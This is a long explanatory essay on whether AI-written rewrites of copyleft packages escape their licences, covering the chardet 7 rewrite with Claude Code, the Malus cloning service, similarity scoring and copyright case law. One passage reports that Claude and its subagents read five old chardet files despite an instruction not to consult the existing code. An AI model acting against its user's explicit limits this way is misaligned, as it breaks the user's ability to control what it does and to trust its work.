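In 2015 Guido van Rossum, who created Python, asked Blanchard about adding chardet to the standard library, the set of packages included in every Python installation. The plan failed because of the LGPL. Companies build Python into products, many of them closed, and the LGPL would have imposed obligations on them that the rest of Python does not. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker quotes the Python Software Foundation's policy, which requires contributors to license their code under Apache 2.0 or the Academic Free License, both of which are permissive.

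Blanchard could not switch to one of those licences on his own, because he owned only part of the code. The copyright file that Debian, a version of Linux, keeps for chardet also lists Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim and another former maintainer, Ian Cordasco. He would have needed permission from all of them, or new code that contained none of theirs. In 2021 he wrote that he would change the licence if he could.

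He was also unhappy with how chardet worked. It ran dozens of small detectors on the same text, each looking for a particular encoding or language, so every language he added made it slower. Version 6.0.0, which he released on 22 February 2026, was much more accurate than version 5.2.0 but processed only 11 files a second, down from 55.

### Five days with Claude

Blanchard began the rewrite three days later. He typed a list of requirements on his phone. The new version had to be fast and accurate, and it had to keep chardet's name and public interface, meaning the functions that other programs call. It could not be based on any GPL or LGPL code.

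Blanchard used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to turn the list into a design document and then a detailed plan that started with the tests. He opened an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the existing chardet code or use any GPL or LGPL source. Claude wrote the program, while Blanchard reviewed it, tested it and asked for changes. The work took five days, and he thought it would have taken him months at best on his own. He also used Claude because he knew the old code so well that people would doubt the independence of anything he wrote himself.

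Claude still read some of the old code despite Blanchard's instructions. Soon after the release, Willison pointed out in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (2026) that the published plan had Claude consult one old file, charsets.py, which lists encodings and their properties. Blanchard later searched his session transcripts and found that Claude had read four other old files.

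He had pointed Claude to three of the five files, including charsets.py, because he had written nearly all of their contents. He wanted the data in them, such as which languages use which encodings. Claude opened a fourth to check how programs call the older versions.

The fifth file, universaldetector.py, is harder to dismiss. Blanchard had asked Claude to support some options from version 6.0.0, and its subagents (helper agents that each handle part of a task) decided to read the whole file to see how those options behaved. The 567-line file contains parts of Mozilla's original design. Blanchard called this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid".

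Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier, and the transcripts show it never opened the old files that did most of the detecting. Blanchard adds that 510 of the 567 lines are his own. That count comes from git blame, which credits each line to whoever last changed it, so a line that Pilgrim wrote and Blanchard adjusted counts as Blanchard's. His claim in March that he had started "with no access to the old source tree" was too generous, as the transcripts prove, though he deserves some credit for publishing them.

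### Faster and more accurate

Chardet's original release notes date version 7.0.0 to 2 March 2026, though reports differ by a day or so. The notes describe a rewrite under the MIT licence that runs 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0 when compiled, or 28 times as fast in ordinary Python. The rewrite identified the encoding of 96.8% of 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points more than its predecessor.

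These are the project's own measurements, and the accuracy figure had a flaw. Chardet relies on statistics learned from sample text, and according to the current changelog, some articles in the test files were also among the samples, which can inflate the score. Blanchard removed the overlap and retrained the program for version 7.4.0 in late March. According to chardet's project page, that version scored 99.3% on a larger set of 2,517 files, compared with 88.2% for version 6.0.0, so the improvement does not seem to depend on the overlap.

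The release notes also called version 7.0.0 a "drop-in replacement", but it returned different names for some encodings than version 5 had. The change was undocumented, and Blanchard restored the old names nine days later.

### Pilgrim's objection

On 4 March, after almost fifteen years of silence, Pilgrim opened an issue on the project's GitHub page titled "No right to relicense this project". He thanked the maintainers for their work and called chardet a success story for free software, but said they were violating the LGPL by releasing modified code under another licence. He thought it irrelevant that they called version 7.0.0 a complete rewrite, because they had had "ample exposure" to the original, and he said using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

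Blanchard conceded the point about exposure and told Pilgrim that the strict separation of a clean room "did not exist here". But he called the clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself". Its purpose is to make sure the new program isn't a derivative work, and he believed he could show this by measuring the result.

Blanchard was right about the purpose. The LGPL covers chardet's code and works based on it, but it does not forbid someone who has read the code from writing another encoding detector. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, also saw no basis for applying the LGPL to version 7.0.0. But Blanchard's concession meant that he could not explain away a suspicious resemblance, as the makers of a clean-room BIOS could, so he had to show that there was none.

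### What JPlag can and cannot show

His main evidence came from JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch students who copy each other's programming homework. It converts each program into a series of tokens, which stand for basic steps such as starting a loop or calling a function. It then finds runs of tokens that both programs share and calculates how much of each program those runs cover. For Python, it normally ignores runs shorter than twelve tokens.

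JPlag ignores names, comments and layout. If one student adds up a list of prices in a variable called "total" and another copies the loop but calls the variable "cost", JPlag produces identical tokens for both. A copier therefore has to change the code's structure, not just its words, to get a low similarity score.

Version 7.0.0 scored at most 1.29% similarity to the previous release and 0.64% to version 1.1, while other releases mostly scored about 80% to 93% against each other. When Blanchard repeated the comparison with version 6.0.0, JPlag found three matching runs totaling 47 tokens, none of which anyone would bother to copy. One loaded other parts of the program, another set up the command-line tool, and the third was a coincidental match between a list of language codes and some unrelated settings.

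Blanchard also reports an average similarity of 0.04%, but that figure is less informative because version 6.0.0 contained over 280,000 lines of automatically generated language data, so almost any overlap would be a tiny share of the whole. The same data lowers the average in his comparison of versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 to 3.3%, even though the detection code carried over. The maximum similarity for that pair, which is based on the program with the larger share of matching code, is 80%.

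*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) raised the more basic problem that code can be derived from other code without resembling it. If an AI model translated chardet into Lisp, a language that looks nothing like Python, the similarity would be very low, yet most people would agree that the result was derived from chardet. Likewise, a French translation of an English novel shares few words with the original, but the translator needs permission. Pilgrim's Python version of chardet also looked quite different from Mozilla's C++, but he treated it as Mozilla's work in another language and kept the licence.

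Corbet's example shows that a low score does not prove independence, but it does not show that chardet 7 is a translation. A translation into Lisp would normally keep the original's design, and Blanchard says the new design is different. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through twelve stages in order, each of which either settles the answer or narrows the list of candidates, instead of running dozens of detectors side by side with their own scores. JPlag cannot test this claim, so somebody has to read both programs.

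An experiment later in the year tested how low a similarity score an AI agent's rewrite can get when the agent has the original code. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave agents full copies of six copyleft Python projects and asked them to rewrite each one with a new architecture. Three AI models each rewrote every project three times, producing 54 rewrites. The agents then tried to repair their code until it passed a fixed set of tests, with no human edits, and 46 of the rewrites passed.

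Forty-two of the 54 attempts scored below 25% on JPlag, and six scored below 5%. Scores varied widely between identical attempts. One model rewrote algo, a tool for setting up private networks, three times from the same instructions, scoring 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. A developer could therefore run an agent several times and publish only the version with the lowest score. For every combination of model and project, the lowest of the three scores was 17.2% or less.

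Moumoula and colleagues also compared rewrites of different projects, which had no reason to resemble each other. These pairs had a median score of 3% and a maximum of 10.5%. Chardet's 1.29% is what one would expect from unrelated programs, but an agent that can read the original code can score nearly as low. The lowest score among the 54 rewrites was 1.8%, though the gap between that and chardet's score is too small to prove much. Five of the six projects were applications that mostly call other people's machine-learning packages, whereas chardet's value lies in its own methods, so the same experiment on chardet might turn out differently.

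They advise judging a rewrite by records of how the developer made it, such as the prompts, the logs and the files the agent could open. Blanchard has published such records, which are better evidence than the score he first relied on. The records can show which files Claude read during those five days, but not what it retained from training. Blanchard found that Claude could describe much of the old chardet's design from memory, with some mistakes.

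### The name and the second change of licence

Corbet thought that far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had released the same code as a new package with a name such as "detectchar". Blanchard agrees and says he considered doing this. He kept the name so that users would get the faster version with their next update, since many projects would never have switched to a new package.

Critics objected that Blanchard claimed the new code was independent but kept the chardet name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own identity, and that Blanchard kept the old one because "the value is in the name". Thousands of projects already list chardet as a dependency. Meeker considers the name a matter for trademark law rather than copyright, and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control it after so many years of maintaining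 the project.

Keeping the name passed some of the dispute on to other people. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Feldroy (2026) describes preparing a release of Cookiecutter, a tool that creates the starting files for new software projects. A warning appeared because one of Cookiecutter's dependencies accepted only versions of chardet before 7. Feldroy was eager to try the rewrite, but had to consider the licensing dispute before raising the version number.

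On 24 March, with version 7.3.0, Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which, unlike MIT, doesn't require users to keep a copyright notice. He applied the change to all earlier releases of version 7, and the changelog now describes version 7.0.0 as 0BSD-licensed, although it came out under MIT. He switched to avoid the question of whether anyone owns the copyright in code that an AI wrote. The change didn't resolve Pilgrim's objection, because if version 7 is a derivative work, Blanchard had no more right to choose 0BSD than MIT. Meeker notes that the Python policy doesn't list either licence, though she doubts that either would be an obstacle.

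Corbet predicted in March that the new licence would stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work. So far he has been right. In June, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treated the legal outcome as open, and nobody appears to have reported a lawsuit since. Chardet's documentation still lists the licence as 0BSD, and Blanchard was still releasing new versions in August.

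### Chardet and Malus compared

People often mention chardet and Malus together because both used AI to replace copyleft code with code under less restrictive terms. Malus, as described, keeps the original further away from whoever writes the new code. MalusCorp says its coding agents never see the original, whereas Blanchard had worked on chardet for over a decade and Claude read five of its files. But anyone can check Blanchard's account against the transcripts he provided, while MalusCorp offers no evidence for its own. A court might well prefer an imperfect process with good records to a perfect one that nobody can verify. Both processes are also affected by any exposure the AI models had to the original code during training.

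The documents that guided the coding also differed, in that a Malus specification describes an existing package, while Blanchard's design document described a new program with a new way of detecting encodings and took mainly the interface and some data from the old chardet. This helps his case, because a program with a new design has fewer places where the old code's expression could survive. But his document separated the new code from the old less than a Malus specification does, because he knew the old code when he wrote the requirements and Claude could access it while working.

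Blanchard also chose the approach, reviewed the output and kept fixing mistakes for months, and in the changelog he takes responsibility for Claude's work. Malus customers only have to upload a list and pay. If a clone fails six months later, the customer has to repair code that no human has read.

Blanchard's use of the old name caused him a lot of trouble, but Malus doesn't raise the same problem because its customers receive private copies. The original stays on npm under its own name and licence, and nobody else's software changes. As a result, the maintainer may never find out about the clone. Pilgrim could object within two days because Blanchard had announced the rewrite on the project's own page, while a company that bought a clone of an AGPL package would have good reason to keep quiet.

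The chardet rewrite and Malus have only partly the same purpose. Blanchard had said for years that he wanted to get rid of the LGPL, but he also wanted a better chardet, and he gave the result to everyone, including the people who objected to it. A Malus clone is supposed to do exactly what the original does, so the customer pays to be free of the licence and for any protection against future sabotage by a maintainer.

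## The view that an AI clone is a new and lawful work

People who think AI clones are lawful start from the rule in *Baker v. Selden* that copyright protects expression but not the system behind it. They argue that if a clone contains none of the original's protected expression, the original's licence does not apply to it, whether a person or an AI wrote the clone and even if the writer had read the original many times.

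On this view, a clean room is only a form of evidence, and a developer without one can still win by showing that the two programs differ, as Blanchard tried to do with JPlag. American courts compare programs more thoroughly than JPlag does, using a test from a case about stolen code.

### The rewrite at Altai

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, Adapter, translated the program's requests for three operating systems, so the rest of the program could stay the same on all of them. In January 1984 a programmer named Arney left for a rival, Altai, and took Adapter's source code with him. He used it to write a similar component called Oscar without telling anyone. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992), about 30% of Oscar's code came from Adapter.

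Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai's president, James Williams, asked Arney which sections he had copied, locked away the stolen code and kept Arney out of the repair work. Williams then gave eight programmers who had never worked on Oscar a description of the operating system services the program had to deal with. They took about six months to replace the copied sections. Altai accepted that it owed $364,444 for the first version, but Computer Associates argued that the new version infringed too, because its structure still resembled Adapter's.

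Judge Walker agreed that copyright in a program can cover its structure as well as its lines of code. A clone with no matching lines could therefore still infringe, just as a playwright can infringe by taking a novel's plot and characters without copying a sentence.

The harder question was how much of a program's structure copyright protects. In 1986 another appeals court had treated a program's overall purpose as its only idea. Anything not necessary to that purpose counted as expression, which gave the first company in a market a lot of protection. Walker rejected this approach because a program consists of many smaller routines, each with its own idea. He set out a three-step test, and Altai won under it.

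Both the trial judge and Walker assumed that Altai had access to Adapter's code when it wrote the new version. Altai had used something close to a clean room, but it won without having to prove that its programmers had no access to the code. This strongly supports Blanchard's argument that the clean room is only a means to an end.

Anyone who clones an open source package is also in a better legal position than Altai, which still faced a claim for misusing trade secrets when the appeal ended. Published code contains no trade secrets, and its licence lets anyone read it.

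### The three steps applied to left-pad

The first step, abstraction, is to describe the original program at several levels of detail. At the highest level, left-pad adds characters to the front of text until it reaches a set length. One level down, it accepts the text, the length and an optional filler character, and returns the result. The next level is the steps it follows. The version that made the news in 2016 converts the input to text, uses a space if it has no filler, subtracts the text's length from the target and adds one filler character at a time in a loop. The lowest level is the code itself, with short names such as "str" and "len" and a counter that starts at minus one.

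The second step, filtration, removes everything that copyright does not protect, starting with ideas and any code that efficiency dictates. If there are only one or two practical ways to carry out an idea, protecting them would amount to protecting the idea, so lawyers say that the idea and its expression have merged.

A court also removes elements dictated by outside circumstances, such as the computer's hardware, the other programs the software must work with, the needs of the customer's industry and common programming practice. Walker compared these elements to stock scenes in fiction. Anyone writing about Nazi Germany may include a beer hall without copying earlier authors who did. The programmer Philip Greenspun gives the example of a program for a large company that stores its records in a relational database. The programmer cannot claim copyright in that choice, because customers of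 that size expect it.

This step removes almost all of left-pad. It removes the program's purpose because that is an idea, and the three inputs and their order because existing programs already supply them that way. It removes the rule about using a space because that is part of what left-pad does. It also removes the subtraction of one length from the other, which is the obvious way to find how many characters are missing, and the loop, because every programmer uses loops.

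The choice of names remains, and perhaps the counter, which starts at minus one where most programmers would have started at zero. The third step, comparison, is to check whether the clone contains any of these remaining elements and how much they matter to the original as a whole. A clone that creates all the padding at once has no counter to compare. Even if a clone started a counter at minus one, a court would probably consider the similarity too minor to matter.

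Filtration left almost nothing of Adapter either, although it was a commercial product. The new Oscar shared virtually no lines of code with it. A few lists of the information that passes between routines looked similar, but they were a minor part of the program. The operating systems determined which services both programs used, and the trial judge thought the overall layout was too simple and obvious to deserve any weight.

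Computer Associates warned that companies would stop investing in program design if rivals could reuse so much of it. Walker replied that hard work alone does not earn copyright, as the Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier in a case about a telephone directory. Ten years of work on a package therefore gives a maintainer no stronger claim to its functions than a weekend's work would.

The test is less helpful to someone cloning a large package. Anyone writing ten thousand lines of code has to decide how to divide the work among routines, what each routine passes to the next and how to store the data. Some of those choices will be neither efficient nor standard, so more will survive filtration. Walker conceded that the limits of protection for a program's structure were "not completely clear". The test is also awkward to apply. Digital Law Online, a legal treatise by the computer scientist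 Lee Hollaar, explains that the test's terms are unfamiliar to the technical experts who have to help the court use them. Hollaar and four other computer scientists, including the expert who had advised the trial judge in *Altai*, discussed the problem in a brief to another court.

Among the things to filter out, Walker listed material that had entered the public domain through "freely accessible program exchanges". Open source developers keep their copyright, so a court would not filter out their code just because anyone can download it. A seller of clones could misread Walker's phrase as covering GitHub.

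### Clean-room code as an exhibit

In *NEC v. Intel*, an engineer wrote code in a clean room as evidence for the trial rather than as a product. Intel accused NEC of copying its 8086 and 8088 chips' microcode, the instructions that tell a processor's circuits how to carry out each command. Tech Monitor reported when the hearings ended that the engineer received the hardware, but neither company's microcode, and had to write his own. NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences.

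Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that copyright covers microcode but that Intel had failed to prove infringement. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Clean-room design*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, he concluded that similarities in certain routines came from the need for compatibility, and so probably involved no creativity. He based this on a version written by an engineer who had never seen Intel's code. If that engineer still wrote much the same routine, the hardware probably left little choice.

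This use of a clean room could help even a defendant who had seen the original. Suppose a maintainer sues the payroll company over its clone of the date package and points to a suspiciously similar routine. The company could have a programmer who does not know the package write a new version from the specification. If the programmer's routine looked the same, the clone's resemblance to the original would be much less suspicious.

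The company would probably have to arrange and pay for this experiment itself. Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, held that the accused party must show that there were few ways to express an idea. His ruling is also a weaker precedent than *Altai*, because he was a trial judge, whose rulings do not bind other courts. Intel would have lost in any case. Tech Monitor reported that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by letting chips ship without the copyright notice the law then required.

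### Copying an interface

To replace a package without any change to the customer's program, a clone has to copy the package's interface, which consists of the names of its functions and the inputs they take. If the payroll program calls a function named "addDays" and supplies a date followed by a number, the clone needs a function with that name and those inputs in that order.

*Google v. Oracle* was about an interface of this kind. In the Java language, declaring code names a task and lists its inputs, and implementing code performs the task. Stanford's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021) explains that Google copied roughly 11,500 lines from Java so that programmers who knew the language could easily write software for Android phones. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman notes that nobody disputed that Google wrote all of Android's implementing code itself.

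The trial judge ruled that copyright did not cover the declaring code, but the appeals court reversed that ruling. A jury then found that Google's copying was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but the appeals court overturned that too. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google, six to two, holding that the copying was fair use.

The majority did not decide whether copyright covers declaring code, but assumed "purely for argument's sake" that it does (U.S. Copyright Office, 2021). Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle* says the justices did not want to answer more than they had to while the technology and the business around it were changing so fast. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the majority had skipped this question, the first in the case. In his dissent, he concluded that copyright did protect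 the declaring code and that Google's use of it was "anything but fair" (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

Plagiarism Today says it is easy to imagine a Malus customer relying on this decision, though it calls the ruling very fact-specific. The customer would have a good argument, because an ideal clone copies only the interface and implements it with new code. But Google used the copied lines to build a new platform for phones, whereas a Malus clone does the same job as the original in the same setting. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) describes the holding as formally "relatively narrow", and a court could decide that it doesn't extend to a direct replacement.

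The customer could also argue that under *Altai* a court should filter out the interface, because existing programs dictate it. The Supreme Court did not rule on that argument, so it is still available. The issue hardly matters for left-pad, whose interface is one name and three inputs. The maintainer of a package such as lodash, with hundreds of functions, could more plausibly claim that choosing and arranging them took some creativity.

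### The European rule

European law is clearer about copying what a program does. SAS Institute sells statistical software, and its customers write programs in a language SAS invented. World Programming made a rival product that could run those programs, and tried to make it produce the same output from the same input. The company had bought copies of a learning edition of the SAS software and studied how the software behaved, but had never seen the source code.

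In *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a program's functionality, programming language and data file format are not forms of expression. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let companies monopolise ideas and hold back technical progress. It also held that anyone licensed to use a program may observe, study and test it to learn the ideas behind it, and that the owner cannot use the licence to prevent this.

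*The scope of computer program protection after SAS* (Gervais and Derclaye, 2012) argues that the judgment leaves some protection for interfaces, but only to the extent that they reflect the author's creative choices. The outcome for a large interface such as lodash's is therefore uncertain in Europe too.

The judges emphasized that World Programming had no access to the source code. They warned that a company might infringe if it obtained the code that handles the language or the file format and used it to write similar parts of its own program. Which account of Malus is right therefore matters in Europe. If the agents that write its specifications read only documentation, Malus is in much the same position as World Programming. If they read source code, a customer could still argue that the clone contains no protected expression, but could not rely on this judgment alone.

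Copying from a user manual into another program may also infringe copyright in the manual. The Court of Justice found that individual commands, options and formulas in the SAS manual were not protected, but that their choice, sequence and combination could be. If a Malus agent copied explanations from a package's documentation into the clone's help text, the maintainer might have a claim even if all the code was new.

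### Who holds this view, and how firmly

The lawyer Richard Fontana gave the best-known opinion in favour of the chardet rewrite. In a comment that Willison quotes, he wrote that he did not "currently see any basis" for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to be released under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one or offered another workable theory of how it broke the licence. He added that he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence, even if he had rewritten everything without AI.

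Fontana's opinion carries weight because he helped write version 3 of the LGPL, the successor to the version that chardet used. But he said it was not legal advice, and his reasoning depends on what critics had found so far. It would no longer hold if somebody identified a protected passage of Mozilla's or Pilgrim's code in version 7. Claude did read some of the old files, but that would not be enough unless expression from them survived in the new version.

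Meeker considers Fontana's analysis "probably" right on copyright, and thinks the quarrel continued because it was also about what the open source community expects of its members. She calls Blanchard's effort one of the more conscientious she has seen. She also argues for using AI in clean rooms generally, because no developer can prove complete isolation from open source code, which anyone can read, and an AI can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person responsible for the new program. She doubts, on practical rather than legal grounds, that cloning a package merely to escape copyleft is usually worth the effort.

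Meredith Rose, a copyright specialist at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, goes further than either of them, because she was talking about push-button cloning rather than one careful rewrite. She told 404 Media that it was "technically correct under the law as far as I can tell", though she found the idea "kind of wild" because courts had accepted clean rooms partly for the labour they involved. Plagiarism Today similarly says that someone who avoids copying code will most likely avoid infringing. It says this approach would work much less well on a novel, where copyright also protects characters and settings.

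Willison, a programmer rather than a lawyer, leaned towards thinking the chardet rewrite was legitimate but found the arguments on both sides "entirely credible". He also repeated an argument he had seen elsewhere, that it would be absurd if Blanchard's years of volunteer work on chardet barred him from ever writing another encoding detector. That would also be a strange result under *Altai*, whose test compares programs and does not disqualify people from writing them.

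Other specialists are undecided. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft licences, wrote under the username bkuhn that he was leading an analysis of the chardet case that would take a long time. He advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime.

Fontana and Meeker judged a program whose code and development records anyone can inspect. Neither endorsed the clones that Malus delivers privately, and Rose described the method in general. All three opinions support the claim that an AI clone can be lawful, but a court would still have to examine each clone.

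### What has to be true of the clone

The argument works only if the finished clone contains no protected expression, including structure that remains protected after filtration. To check this, someone must compare how the two programs divide up their work and decide which similarities were unavoidable. For a sizable package, this would cost far more than Malus charges for the clone.

The specification also has to describe what the package does and leave out how its author chose to write it. A specification of left-pad can include "Use a space if the caller gives no filler", because any replacement must behave that way. It should not include "Start a counter at minus one and raise it before each comparison", because the original programmer was free to write that part differently. One such line would do little harm, but the specification of a large package could contain many. The description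 Williams gave Altai's eight programmers was safer because it covered only the services their code had to handle.

If the specification describes only function, a remaining similarity may be a coincidence, which Walker thought quite possible when only a few solutions are efficient. But that defence requires the new code's author to have worked independently, which is hard to show when the author is an AI model that probably saw the original in training.

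## The view that an AI clone is still a copy

Pilgrim objected to the chardet rewrite because Blanchard knew the old code. Other critics extend that objection to the AI model, which was probably trained on the original code and so isn't free of its influence in any clean room. They also argue that a detailed specification can carry protected structure from the old program into the new one, and that buying a clone to escape a licence may count against a company in court.

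### What the model has already read

Columbia's second team had never seen IBM's BIOS. Malus may keep the original away from its coding agent during the job, but the model behind the agent learned to program from enormous amounts of public code. Corbet wrote that Claude's training data "surely included" every earlier version of chardet. If one model writes both the specification and the program, the arrangement resembles a single programmer reading the original, then writing the replacement after promising not to look at the original again.

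Under American law, copying can infringe copyright even if the copier has forgotten the source. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in the Chiffons' song "He's So Fine", although the judge accepted that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. Harrison could testify about how he wrote his song, but a model's explanation of where its code came from would be very weak evidence.

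But Harrison lost because the tunes matched. Altai's victory showed that exposure alone is not enough, so a maintainer who proves that a model trained on a package must still show that the clone contains the package's protected expression. Training exposure mainly weakens the defence that a suspicious similarity is a coincidence. How much depends on how often models reproduce their training data.

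### How much code models reproduce

A match between a model's output and its training data does not prove memorisation, because a model may write the same short function as a programmer without having memorised it. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) therefore compared pairs of closely related models. Only one model in each pair had extra training on a particular collection of code. If only that model reproduced a function, the extra training was the likely cause.

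The researchers tested four open models on code in up to five programming languages. They chose functions of 10 to 50 lines and used another AI model to pick out those with meaningful logic, up to 5,000 from each collection. They gave each model some of the preceding code and the function's opening, which contains its name and inputs, and had it write the rest of the function.

The model with the extra training reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions almost word for word when its partner did not. A further 0.3% to 3.4% came back as code that looked different but behaved the same. A coding agent checked behaviour by running both versions on about ten inputs, and the researchers counted a match if at least 80% of the results agreed. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model with the extra training reproduced that logic in a completely restructured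 function, while its partner wrote something unrelated.

At these rates, a clone of a package with 300 such functions would contain one to three nearly identical to the original. This rough estimate could be too low. The largest model in the study, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), memorised more than a 7-billion version trained on the same data, and Malus may well rent something larger. The comparison also misses code that both models had learned earlier. But the estimate could also be too high, because the models in the study had a piece of the original code to continue, while a Malus coding agent should have only a specification. Some matches may also have occurred because the extra training made the model a better programmer, rather than because it had memorised the code.

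Meeus and colleagues treat leaking a program's logic as a violation of the owner's rights. That may be true of a bank's secret trading program, but the logic of a published package is neither secret nor protected by copyright. The near-identical functions would therefore be more useful to a maintainer, as would any restructured ones that kept protected parts of the original's design.

The restructured functions weaken the evidence from similarity scores. In tests of the largest model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that matched in behaviour. A low score like chardet's therefore can't rule out that the model worked from memory.

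A clone maker could answer the objection by using a model never trained on copyleft code. But filtering code by licence is difficult, because programmers copy code between projects, sometimes without its licence. A model can therefore learn a GPL function from a project labelled as MIT-licensed.

### Famous small packages

Models are more likely to memorise code that appears many times in their training data. In the Python tests, functions that the largest model reproduced with similar text averaged 4.8 near-copies in the training collection, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce in either form. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models memorise licence texts, probably because so many projects include them, and suggests that snippets that are easier to learn may also be easier to memorise.

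Left-pad and is-number are tiny, and developers have often stored copies of such packages alongside their own programs. So if a Malus agent reproduces any package from memory, it will probably be one of these.

They also have the least for copyright to protect, as the *Altai* test shows for left-pad. Even a word-for-word clone might therefore give its maintainer only a weak claim. (The one clone of is-number that anybody has examined in public was quite different from the original.)

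A buyer has more reason to worry about a long, unusual routine in a popular package, especially if many other projects have copied it. Its popularity makes the model more likely to have memorised it, and its author had more freedom in how to write it.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

Some copyright owners argue that the copying happens earlier, when the model memorises a work. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely for GEMA. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court found that OpenAI infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in answers.

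The court reasoned that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters (translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). It did not think it needed to decide exactly how memorisation works. An exception in European law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to the training itself.

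A few days earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about models. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over an image generator. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the London court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because its parameters contained learned patterns and did not store or reproduce Getty's works.

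The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the Munich ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to memorisation that is only a side effect of training.

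The dispute about parameters mostly doesn't affect someone who buys a clone. If the Munich court is right, a model that can reproduce a package may contain a copy of it, and the company that built the model may be liable. But the buyer receives the program, not the model, so a court would still have to look for protected expression in the program.

The part of the Munich ruling about ChatGPT's answers is more relevant, because it treats memorised text as an infringement when it reappears. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the European Union's highest court took a similar view in November 2026, suggesting that Google could be liable if Gemini's answers infringe. The adviser's opinion does not bind the judges. Neither the lyrics case nor the Gemini case settles how a court should treat a program that an AI has rewritten in new words.

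### The case against GitHub Copilot

The leading American case about AI and open source code began in 2022, when programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot. In their complaint, the programmers alleged that the companies had trained Copilot on "all available public GitHub repositories", and gave examples of it reproducing their code almost exactly, without their names, copyright notices or licence terms.

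By the time *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* reached the Ninth Circuit, the complaint contained no ordinary claim of copyright infringement. The appeal concerned a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing or altering copyright notices and similar information. On 16 September 2026, Judge Miller (2026) ruled against the programmers, holding that Copilot had not removed notices from existing copies of their code because it created "new works that never contained that information".

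A work can be new and still infringe, as an unauthorised translation does, so those words don't show that a clone is lawful. Miller was deciding whether anyone had removed a notice, and his reasoning expressly covers "a similar or derivative work" that lacks one. Even CCIA, an industry group that filed a brief supporting GitHub, says in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability.

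The ruling makes it harder for maintainers to sue just because a clone lacks their notice. It would not protect a service whose agent copied a source file and deleted the licence at the top. The programmers' two remaining claims, for breach of contract, were not part of the appeal.

### What a specification can carry over

A ghostwriter working from someone else's detailed outline of every scene in a novel could produce a book that infringes without ever opening the original. A clone written from a specification can infringe in the same way. The more of a package's undocumented behaviour the specification covers, the closer it may come to describing the code's internal structure, parts of which copyright may still protect.

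Some of a program's behaviour also consists of material that somebody wrote or selected. Faker, a package its author sabotaged in 2022, generates invented names and addresses for testing software. It picks these from lists, so a clone would need the same lists to produce the same names. A court could treat the choice of entries as creative. In that case, the coding agent would receive protected material through the specification.

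A recent case about legal research shows how an intermediate document can infringe. Ross Intelligence wanted to build an AI search engine for court decisions to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross hired LegalEase to produce about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court decisions, some of which answered the question well and others badly. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes.

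The trial judge compared the questions with both the headnotes and the court decisions. If a question closely followed a headnote but differed from the decision, its wording must have come from the headnote. He found this beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), upheld his ruling on 29 September. Ross lost even though its search engine showed users only passages from court decisions, which are free to copy.

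By analogy, a specification could infringe even if the finished clone contains nothing protected. A maintainer could also adapt the trial judge's comparison by checking the specification against both the source code and the public documentation. If the specification matched the code on an internal detail that the documentation never mentions, the agent that wrote it had probably read the code or remembered it. This would be a good test of MalusCorp's claim that its first set of agents reads only documentation.

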